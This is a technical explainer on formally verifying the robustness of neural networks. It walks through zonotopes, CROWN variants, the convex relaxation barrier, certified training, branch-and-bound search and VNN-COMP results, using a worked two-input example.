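Zonotopes handle the weights and biases of a layer exactly, but not an unstable ReLU. Where an exact tool would cut the set in two, a zonotope tool encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new term for the position between them. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, both lines have slope u/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 0.5 and the outputs become:

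h1 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3

h2 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e4

When the tool adds these, e2 cancels, so the sum is at most 1.5, compared with 2 for intervals. The lower bound on the margin at t = 1.2 improves to −0.3, which is still inconclusive.

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues took this approach from abstract interpretation, a method for analyzing ordinary programs, and applied it to neural networks in a tool called AI2. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that AI2 enclosed ReLU more loosely than necessary. DeepZ, also from 2018, uses the parallel lines above and significantly outperformed AI2. Zonotopes are still used in the tools CORA and PyRAT, which Kaulen and colleagues list among the entrants in the 2025 competition.

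### Linear bounds and backward substitution

The parallel lines allow h1 to fall to −0.5, although a ReLU output is never negative. The tightest convex shape around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The third line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). MIPVerify's four inequalities reduce to the same triangle when the on/off variable can take fractional values.

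A linear programming solver can work with these triangles directly, but it is slow on large networks. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, and DeepPoly, a similar method from 2019, keep only one line above and one line below each neuron. The upper line is the triangle's. The lower line is h ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier then works backward from the margin:

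1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each output that has a negative weight with its upper line and each output that has a positive weight with its lower line.
3. It rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smallest.

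In the two-input network, both outputs have negative weights, so the verifier uses the upper lines h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting them gives

m(x) ≥ t − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = t − x1 − 0.5

The smallest value is t − 1.5, at x1 = 1. At t = 1.2 this is −0.3. The zonotope gives the same value because the two methods share their upper lines, and the lower lines don't affect the result here.

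In a deeper network, the verifier needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can start the substitution. It finds them by treating each neuron in turn as the output, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, as long as the verifier can find one straight line above the curve and another below it. Exact solvers that depend on piecewise linearity cannot handle these functions.

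Tighter bounds prove robustness over larger regions. If each input of the two-input network may change by up to ε around the centre, h1 + h2 can reach 2ε. Linear bounds give an upper limit of 3ε, and interval bounds give 4ε. At t = 1.2, interval bounds prove robustness for any ε below 0.3 and linear bounds for any ε below 0.4. The network is actually robust up to 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues measured this provable radius on larger networks, comparing CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the parallel lines of the zonotope. On a handwritten-digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN increased the average radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100 but took 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 for Fast-Lin. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, CROWN increased the radius by 26 percent.

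The same linear bounds underlie the probability bounds of Boetius and colleagues, a later subject.

### The dual approach

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, reached similar bounds by a different route. They cut the connections between layers and put a price on every mismatch. In the two-input network, the neurons' inputs z1 and z2 become free numbers between −1 and 1, with prices p1 and p2 for differing from the values that x1 and x2 dictate. The method then minimizes

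t − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + p1·(z1 − (x1 + x2 − 1)) + p2·(z2 − (x1 − x2))

over all x1, x2, z1 and z2 in their ranges. In the real network, both mismatches are zero and the expression equals the margin. The minimum therefore can't exceed the true smallest margin, whatever the prices. It is also easy to compute, because the expression splits into separate parts for z1, z2 and the inputs.

With both Lagrange multipliers at 0 and t = 1.2, the minimum is −0.8, which is the interval bound. Setting both multipliers to 0.25 raises it to −0.55, and setting both to 0.5 raises it to −0.3. Finding good multipliers is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. The verifier can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound.

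Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, the best Lagrange multipliers give exactly the bound that a linear program with the triangle relaxation would give, so no choice of multipliers can improve on −0.3 in the example. The practical gain was for networks with smooth activation functions. With 300 seconds per problem, their method gave nearly tight bounds on image classifiers for changes of up to about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The 2020 paper *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* reports a further improvement with a different dual formulation.

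### α-CROWN: optimizing the slopes

CROWN sets the slope α of each lower line to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, but the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound on the margin.

A variation of the two-input network shows the difference. Suppose h1 now counts in favour of the correct class, so that the margin is t + h1 − h2. Its true minimum at t = 1.2 is still 0.2. Since h1 has a positive weight, the verifier needs its lower line:

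m(x) ≥ t + α·(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of −0.3. Lowering α raises the bound by the same amount until α reaches 0.5, where the bound is 0.2. The proof then succeeds, and the bound is exact.

α-CROWN automates this adjustment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, start from the fixed rule's kind of bound and improve all the slopes together by following the gradient, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search costs tightness but never soundness. The calculation consists mostly of matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly and linear programming solvers cannot exploit as well.

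For fixed limits l and u on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with triangles. α-CROWN can do better than such a program because it also uses the slopes to tighten l and u. But in the original two-input network, these limits are already exact and the lower lines don't affect the bound, so α-CROWN cannot improve on −0.3. The leading tools handle such cases by splitting them with β-CROWN, an extension that the next section explains.

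### The convex relaxation barrier

All the methods above enclose each neuron separately, using only the range of that neuron's input. Salman and colleagues showed that no such method can do better than a linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron and the tightest limits l and u obtainable in the same way. They called this the convex relaxation barrier, and it also applies to the dual approach.

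They computed the theoretical limit to see how far it lies from the truth, since it would matter little if the gap were small. For each image, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and then one for each wrong class. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a fast backward method by Wong and Kolter, a PGD attack, and the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit.

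The results below are for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images for which the attack found a misclassified version. The other columns give the share that each method could not prove robust.

| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best triangle program | Fast backward method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 percent | 48.7 percent | 65.7 percent | 75.9 percent |
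| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.9 percent | 34.4 percent | 61.6 percent | 71.3 percent |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.4 percent | 14.5 percent | 17.2 percent | 18.3 percent |

The exact solver often ran out of time on the first two networks, so their true figures lie between the attack's and the solver's. Even so, on the network trained against attacks, the solver proved robustness for at least 27 percent of the images that the best triangle program left undecided. Better slopes or multipliers could not have proved robustness for any of these images.

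A second experiment measured the largest ε that the triangle program could prove harmless. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the smallest change that the attack needed was 1.5 to 5 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. The experiment used only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may come from weak attacks rather than loose bounds.

### Getting past the barrier

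The barrier also affects the two-input network. Its limits l and u are exact, but the triangles still allow h1 + h2 to reach 1.5. A verifier can compute a tighter bound by using more information about each neuron or by considering several neurons together.

The triangle for h1 depends only on the sum x1 + x2 − 1. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 is at most x2 and, for the same reason, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding these inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, so the margin is at least 0.2, which proves the network robust at t = 1.2. Each inequality concerns a single neuron but uses the ranges of its individual inputs as well as their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops single-neuron relaxations tighter than the triangle. Its fast propagation algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier.

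The verifier can also constrain the neurons jointly. On the unit square, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 holds whichever neurons are on, and this constraint again gives a margin of at least 0.2. Salman and colleagues mention semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding form of convex optimization, as one way to include interactions within a layer. Semidefinite programming isn't always tighter than the triangle, which can give a better bound for a layer with a single neuron.

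An inequality such as h1 + h2 ≤ x1 is also a cutting plane, an extra constraint that removes only impossible points from a relaxation. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes to its linear bounds through two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A large network has far more valid inequalities than a verifier can use, so these methods have to find the few that improve the bound enough to justify the extra computation.

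### Training networks for provable bounds

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it for provable bounds. With this training, the triangle program came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer, and the exact solver finished every image within its time limit (bottom row of the table above).

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures errors on the training images. Certified training calculates the loss from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins, so the weights change in ways that raise those bounds. One way to raise them is to make neurons stable, because a ReLU that is always on or always off needs no relaxation and so doesn't loosen the bounds.

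In the two-input network, changing the bias of h1 from −1 to −2 keeps its input between −2 and 0, so the neuron is always off. Interval arithmetic then gives an exact lower bound of 0.2 on the margin at t = 1.2. But the network has lost one of its two neurons, so it can represent less. Similarly, *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, found that networks with certified training have sparser activations (fewer neurons are on).

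Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds in this section, yet the best current training methods rely on it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared several of them in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The oldest, interval bound propagation (IBP), mixes the ordinary loss with a loss based on interval bounds and gradually increases ε during training. The newer SABR uses an attack to find a difficult point in the region and propagates only a small box around it. That box doesn't cover the whole region, but the proofs are still sound because α,β-CROWN checks the finished network on all of it.

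These are some of the best combinations they found. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

| Images | ε | Training method | Original images classified correctly | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | IBP | 98.5 percent | 94.0 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP | 71.4 percent | 55.5 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0 percent | 64.1 percent |
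| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP | 52.6 percent | 35.1 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SABR | 54.9 percent | 35.0 percent |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | IBP | 34.2 percent | 20.8 percent |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | SABR | 42.1 percent | 27.4 percent |

Ordinary networks have classified more than 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly for about a decade. They are often larger than networks trained for certification, so the comparison is rough, but certified training at ε = 8/255 clearly reduces accuracy by a large amount. The reduction is small on handwritten digits.

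At ε = 2/255, SABR is well ahead of IBP on both measures, but at 8/255 the share of images proved robust has barely changed since IBP appeared in 2018. CTBENCH had already found that much of the reported advantage of newer methods disappears when researchers tune the older ones equally well.

All the figures in the table are somewhat too high because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose training settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose the settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, every method did worse.

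These networks are also quicker to check. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut α,β-CROWN's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the best combinations of accuracy and robustness stayed the same. For SABR at ε = 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,585 hours to 227. Still, Ladner and colleagues report at least 17 instances without a verdict in the 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark.

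## How do the leading tools combine bounds with case splitting?

At t = 1.2, the margin of the two-input network never falls below 0.2, but linear bounds prove only that it stays above −0.3. The leading verifiers close this gap with branch and bound, which splits the problem only where fast bounds are inconclusive. Each part usually has tighter bounds because it has narrower ranges or fewer unstable neurons.

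### The branch-and-bound loop

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a general loop that finds the smallest margin over a region:

1. Start a list that contains only the whole problem, and set the lowest known margin to infinity.
2. Take a part from the list and split it.
3. Run the network on an input from each new part. If the margin there is lower than the lowest known margin, record it and drop every listed part that cannot go lower.
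4. Compute a lower bound on the margin over each new part. Add the part to the list only if this bound is below the lowest known margin.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the lowest known margin and the lowest bound on the list are almost equal.

To decide only whether a counterexample exists, the verifier starts with the lowest known margin set to 0. It then discards every part with a positive lower bound and stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin. If no parts remain, the network is robust. Boetius and colleagues adapt this loop to bound probabilities, as discussed later.

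A tool built on this loop needs a way to choose the next part, split it and bound it. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the first version of the work, pointed out that older exact tools also fit this description. Reluplex, for example, searches for an input with a negative margin by repairing neurons, and splits on those it has repaired too often.

For the two-input network at t = 1.2, splitting on neurons gives:

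| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.3 | split on the sign of x1 + x2 − 1 |
| h1 off | 0.2 | none, proved |
| h1 on | −0.3 | split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.2 | none, proved |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.2 | none, proved |

With h1 on, h1 equals x1 + x2 − 1 exactly, but the upper line for h2 still allows a sum of 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), so the bound doesn't improve until the verifier also splits on h2. The three remaining cases are the ones Reluplex would check, but each now takes only a few multiplications.

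### Splitting the region or the neurons

A verifier can also cut the region into smaller boxes. If it always halves the longest side of the box, starting with x1, the same proof looks like this:

| Box | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.3 |
| Left half (x1 ≤ 0.5) | 0.53 |
| Right half (x1 ≥ 0.5) | −0.13 |
| Upper and lower quarters of the right half | −0.05 each |
| Parts of those quarters with x1 ≤ 0.75 | 0.37 each |
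| Parts of those quarters with x1 ≥ 0.75 | 0.03 each |

The verifier computes nine bounds and ends with five boxes, compared with five bounds and three cases when it splits neurons.

Input splitting still has advantages. Bunel and colleagues point out that it is simple, that it never creates contradictory cases, and that a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the ranges of neurons in every layer. Splitting a neuron, by contrast, may do little to tighten the ranges in earlier layers.

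These advantages matter most when the network has few inputs. Cutting each pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image produces 2^784 boxes, and cutting only a few pixels leaves most of the uncertainty in place. A neuron can combine information from many pixels, so fixing its state can have a much larger effect than cutting one pixel. Only unstable neurons need splitting, which also limits the number of splits.

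Experiments by Bunel and colleagues largely support this division. On 188 properties of the five-input ACAS Xu networks, their best input-splitting method solved 98.4 percent within an hour. Reluplex solved 79.3 percent in two hours, although it used a different and possibly slower linear programming library. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, the same input-splitting method did much worse than an integer programming solver, and a method that split neurons did best overall. The number of inputs isn't the only factor, since the input-splitting methods did worst on artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs and highly correlated neurons.

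α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of split. For input splits, it can use the linear lower bound it has just computed to choose which input to cut. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, recommends this over a naive choice but notes that it doesn't always help. The tool also bounds many boxes simultaneously on a graphics processor.

### β-CROWN: using the split in the bound

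When a verifier splits on a neuron with input z, one case contains only the inputs with z ≥ 0 and the other only those with z ≤ 0. In each case, plain bound propagation replaces the ReLU with the correct straight line but still minimizes over the whole box, including inputs that belong to the other case. Linear programming can include the constraint on z, but the faster verifier of Xu and colleagues leaves it out.

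*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restored the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier β. The verifier subtracts β·z from the margin if the neuron is on and adds β·z if it is off. As long as β is not negative, neither change can raise the margin for inputs in the case, so the minimum of the changed expression over the whole box is a valid lower bound for the case.

The variation from the previous section, with margin t + h1 − h2, shows the effect. At t = 1.2, with h1 on and the usual upper line for h2, the margin is at least

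0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.3

The minimum over the square is −0.3, at (0, 0). But h1 is off at that point, so it doesn't belong to this case. With the multiplier, the expression becomes

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.3 − β·(x1 + x2 − 1)

At β = 0.25 the minimum over the square is −0.05, and for any β from 0.5 to 1.5 it is 0.2, which proves the case. At β = 2 it falls back to −0.3, so a poor choice loosens the bound but never makes it wrong. (α-CROWN can prove this small example without a split, by adjusting a slope.)

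In a deep network, the verifier adds these terms at each layer as it works backward from the margin to the inputs. The result is

smallest margin in the case ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in the box of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ]

Here β is a list with one multiplier per split neuron. The numbers in a and c come from ordinary CROWN bounds, and P and q carry the effect of the splits. For a box with centre x0 and half-width ε, the inner minimum has a direct formula:

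(a + Pβ)·x0 + q·β + c − ε·(sum of the absolute values of the entries of a + Pβ)

The verifier improves β and the slopes α together by following the gradient, so it needs no linear programming solver and can stop at any time with a valid bound. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are held fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation and the split constraints.

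The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of on and off states never occur in the region, but CROWN alone cannot always rule them out, so it may leave such a case unresolved even after splitting every neuron. With β-CROWN, the bound for a contradictory combination grows without limit as the multipliers grow, and the verifier can detect this.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a one-hour limit per property. These are the averages for 100 properties of one network:

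| Bounding method | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36 percent |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17 percent |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6 percent |

In this comparison, the linear programming tool and β-CROWN used the same rule to choose which neurons to split. β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches, but each took less than half a millisecond on average, compared with more than two seconds for linear programming. The times for the other methods come from their own developers, so they are only roughly comparable.

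### Cutting planes from a solver and from finished cases

Cutting planes can tighten the bound without a split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended bound propagation to accept any constraint of the form

p·z + r·h + s·a ≤ d

where z, h and a list the inputs, outputs and on/off variables of neurons in any layers, and p, r, s and d are fixed numbers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split.

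Two inequalities from the previous section, h1 ≤ x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, can serve as cuts, because x2 equals (z1 − z2 + 1)/2. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the margin of the original two-input network is at least

t − h1 − h2 + (h1 − x2) + (h2 − 1 + x2) = t − 1

This is the exact minimum.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from an integer programming solver, which runs on CPUs while the GPU explores branches. This combination was the first to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, and it proved twice as many instances of the harder oval21 as the best tool in the 2021 competition. But on larger networks, the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts.

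Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the solver by taking cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. Suppose a case is proved with the neurons in a set S on and those in a set T off. No counterexample can have that combination of states, so their method, BICCOS, adds the cut

(sum of a_i over S) − (sum of a_i over T) ≤ (number of neurons in S) − 1

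Such a cut can exclude inputs that exist, but only inputs that the verifier has already proved to be correctly classified.

In the two-input network, proving the case where both neurons are on gives the constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The integer encoding already contains h1 ≤ a1 and h2 ≤ a2, so h1 + h2 is at most 1 in every other case too. The margin is then at least 0.2 on the whole square, so the verifier doesn't need to examine the other cases.

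This shortcut works only if the verifier returns to the whole problem. Within the original search, every other branch already differs from the proved case in at least one split, so a cut that lists all the splits adds nothing. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen the cut by dropping neurons that the proof didn't need. It also collects cuts before the main search by exploring many shallow search trees.

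### Clip-and-Verify: removing what is already proved

A linear bound that fails on a whole box often succeeds on part of it. At t = 1.2, the margin of the two-input network is at least 0.7 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.7. Ordinary input splitting ignores this and cuts the box in half. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the part that still needs a proof, where x1 is at least 0.7.

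Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest box that contains this part. For a box with centre x0 and half-widths ε_j, and a remaining part where a·x + c ≤ 0, the new limit on input i is

( −c − sum over j ≠ i of (a_j·x0_j − |a_j|·ε_j) ) ÷ a_i

This is an upper limit if a_i is positive and a lower limit if a_i is negative. In the example, the new box is 0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 with x2 unchanged. Linear bounds on this box give a bound of −0.03 and leave only the strip x1 ≥ 0.98. The bound there is 0.18, which finishes the proof with three bounds and no split, whereas halving needed nine. On real problems the tool still has to split, and it clips each new box with the constraint from its parent box.

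The method also works with neuron splits, because a condition such as z ≥ 0 implies a linear constraint on the inputs. If h1 is on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which describes a triangle. The smallest box around this triangle is the whole square, so relaxed clipping doesn't shrink the box. Complete clipping uses the constraint directly to tighten the range of each neuron. With one constraint, the tool only has to find the best value of a single multiplier, which it does exactly by sorting a list of candidates. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi with a strict iteration limit took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

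Both kinds of clipping address a weakness of earlier versions of α,β-CROWN, which usually computed the ranges of hidden neurons once and kept them during the search. In one example network, fully recomputing the ranges takes about 10 seconds per part, while updating them from a clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

On three benchmarks that use input splitting, clipping greatly reduced the number of parts:

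| Benchmark | Parts without clipping | Parts with relaxed clipping | Parts with complete clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

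Fewer parts don't always make a proof faster. On nn4sys, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it does more work on each part. But on the hardest control problem tested, which covers a large region of a quadrotor's states, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

For image classifiers, where the tool splits neurons, clipping and BICCOS each help it prove some more instances, and they work best together. The table shows the number of proved instances, and the last column gives an upper limit on how many any tool could prove.

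| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

### NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA

NeuralSAT combines bounds with methods from SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values satisfying a logical formula. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, represent the state of each neuron as a true or false variable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) sets out the resulting loop:

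1. Choose a neuron and set it to on or off.
2. Use the rules learned so far to fix any other neurons that follow from this choice.
3. Use bounds and linear programming to check whether a counterexample is still possible.
4. If it is, continue with another neuron. If it is not, find the choices responsible, learn a rule that forbids them together, and go back to an earlier choice.

In the two-input network, the proof for the case with both neurons on would give the rule "h1 is off or h2 is off". BICCOS expresses the same fact as a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The rule takes effect only once one neuron is fixed on, when it forces the other off, but the inequality can tighten a bound before either is fixed. NeuralSAT also occasionally restarts its search and keeps the rules, so they can apply in other parts of the search.

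PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, is closer to the basic loop but bounds each part with several kinds of zonotope. Its developers write in Kaulen and colleagues that it splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes but splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

CORA also works backward from the property. It repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs and continues with that smaller set, much as clipping does. In the two-input network at t = 1.2, the zonotope from the previous section gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 0.5·e1, where x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1. A counterexample needs a sum above 1.2, so e1 must exceed 0.4 and x1 must exceed 0.7. Two more rounds leave no unsafe inputs, which proves the network robust.

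### Choosing which neuron to split

In the two-input network, splitting on either neuron first leads to three cases. In a large network, a poor early choice can multiply the work in every later branch. Finding the best choice would require solving the whole problem for each candidate neuron, so tools estimate which one to split.

Bunel and colleagues introduced a widely used score called BaBSR. It estimates how much the lower bound would rise if the verifier split a given neuron, based on how loose the neuron's relaxation is and how strongly the neuron affects the margin. The score leaves out effects on other neurons, so one backward pass through the network can score every neuron. This simplification is a problem when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, because fixing one changes many others.

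Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR only to shortlist neurons. It then computes the bounds that would result from splitting each shortlisted neuron and picks the one with the best bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network in the β-CROWN tests above, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average time from 226 to 118 seconds and the timeouts from 6 to 3 percent.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look one step further. For each neuron on the shortlist, their method tries both states, splits a second neuron within each, and scores the outcomes. This is expensive, so the tool does it only for the first few splits and then returns to its usual method. In Marabou, the score for a split that settles p other neurons in one case and q in the other is

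p·q ÷ (p + q + 1)

A split that settles five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a split saves little work if one of its cases is almost as hard as the original problem.

Lookahead helped most on NAP, a benchmark of properties defined by neuron activation patterns. Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 of its 235 instances without lookahead and 47 with it, a gain of 57 percent. Other lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47. The gains elsewhere were much smaller. On four sets of 500 digit-classifier problems, lookahead changed the number solved by between −3 and +11. Adding it to α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved two more of 1,072 instances and shortened the average proof that needed branching by 15 to 24 percent. Lookahead can also slow down easy problems.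 One took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

Trial splits can also show that a neuron doesn't need to be split. If a neuron is on in both cases of a trial split on another neuron, it is on throughout the current part, so the verifier never needs to split it there. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, search for such facts throughout the proof, not only when choosing a split. They report up to 34 percent more proofs of robustness and similar properties in tests with Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

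### Choosing which part to examine next

The order in which a verifier examines the parts matters mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof of robustness has to cover every part. Many tools start with an attack, so the order matters most for counterexamples that the attack missed.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. A part ranks higher if its lower bound is more negative. It also ranks higher if it comes from many splits, because its bound is then less likely to be negative only because it is loose. One version of the paper's tool Oliva always takes the highest-ranked part. Another sometimes takes a lower-ranked part in case the ranking is misleading, but does so less often as the search continues.

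On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools with digit classifiers and up to 80 times as fast with CIFAR-10 classifiers. It worked particularly well where a counterexample existed. The comparison treats first-come, first-served as the standard order for examining the parts, but in 2019 Bunel and colleagues had already given priority to the part with the lowest bound.

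## Which tools solve the most problems, and on what networks?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. In the latest edition, in July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools and solved 94 percent of the problems in the main track. But many of the networks were small, and the teams could tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance.

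### How the competition works

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Networks are stored in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and properties are written in VNN-LIB, a language for stating constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

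The organizers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team picks one of three machines. One has many processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU each. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on a GPU machine.

A correct answer earns 10 points, however fast the tool is, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organizers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark gets zero for that benchmark.

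The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, each rescaled to a maximum of 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, therefore count for no more in total than the 12 instances of cersyve, a benchmark of safety checks for control systems.

### Results in 2026 and 2025

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track of 3,373 instances:

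| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
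| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or equal-best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its developers had proposed seven of the 24, which could have given it an advantage, but it also earned the full 100 points on all 17 benchmarks that other teams proposed.

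The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines methods from the previous sections, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimized slopes, with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and the organizers counted none of its results as incorrect.

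NeuralSAT solved 89 percent of the safeNLP instances, but the organizers counted 86 of its results as incorrect, and the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

The tools differ much more in how many proofs they find than in how many counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits cases, found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27 percent as many proofs. A simple tool may therefore be nearly as useful as α,β-CROWN to a user who mainly wants to find errors.

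The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its main track, for a maximum score of 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
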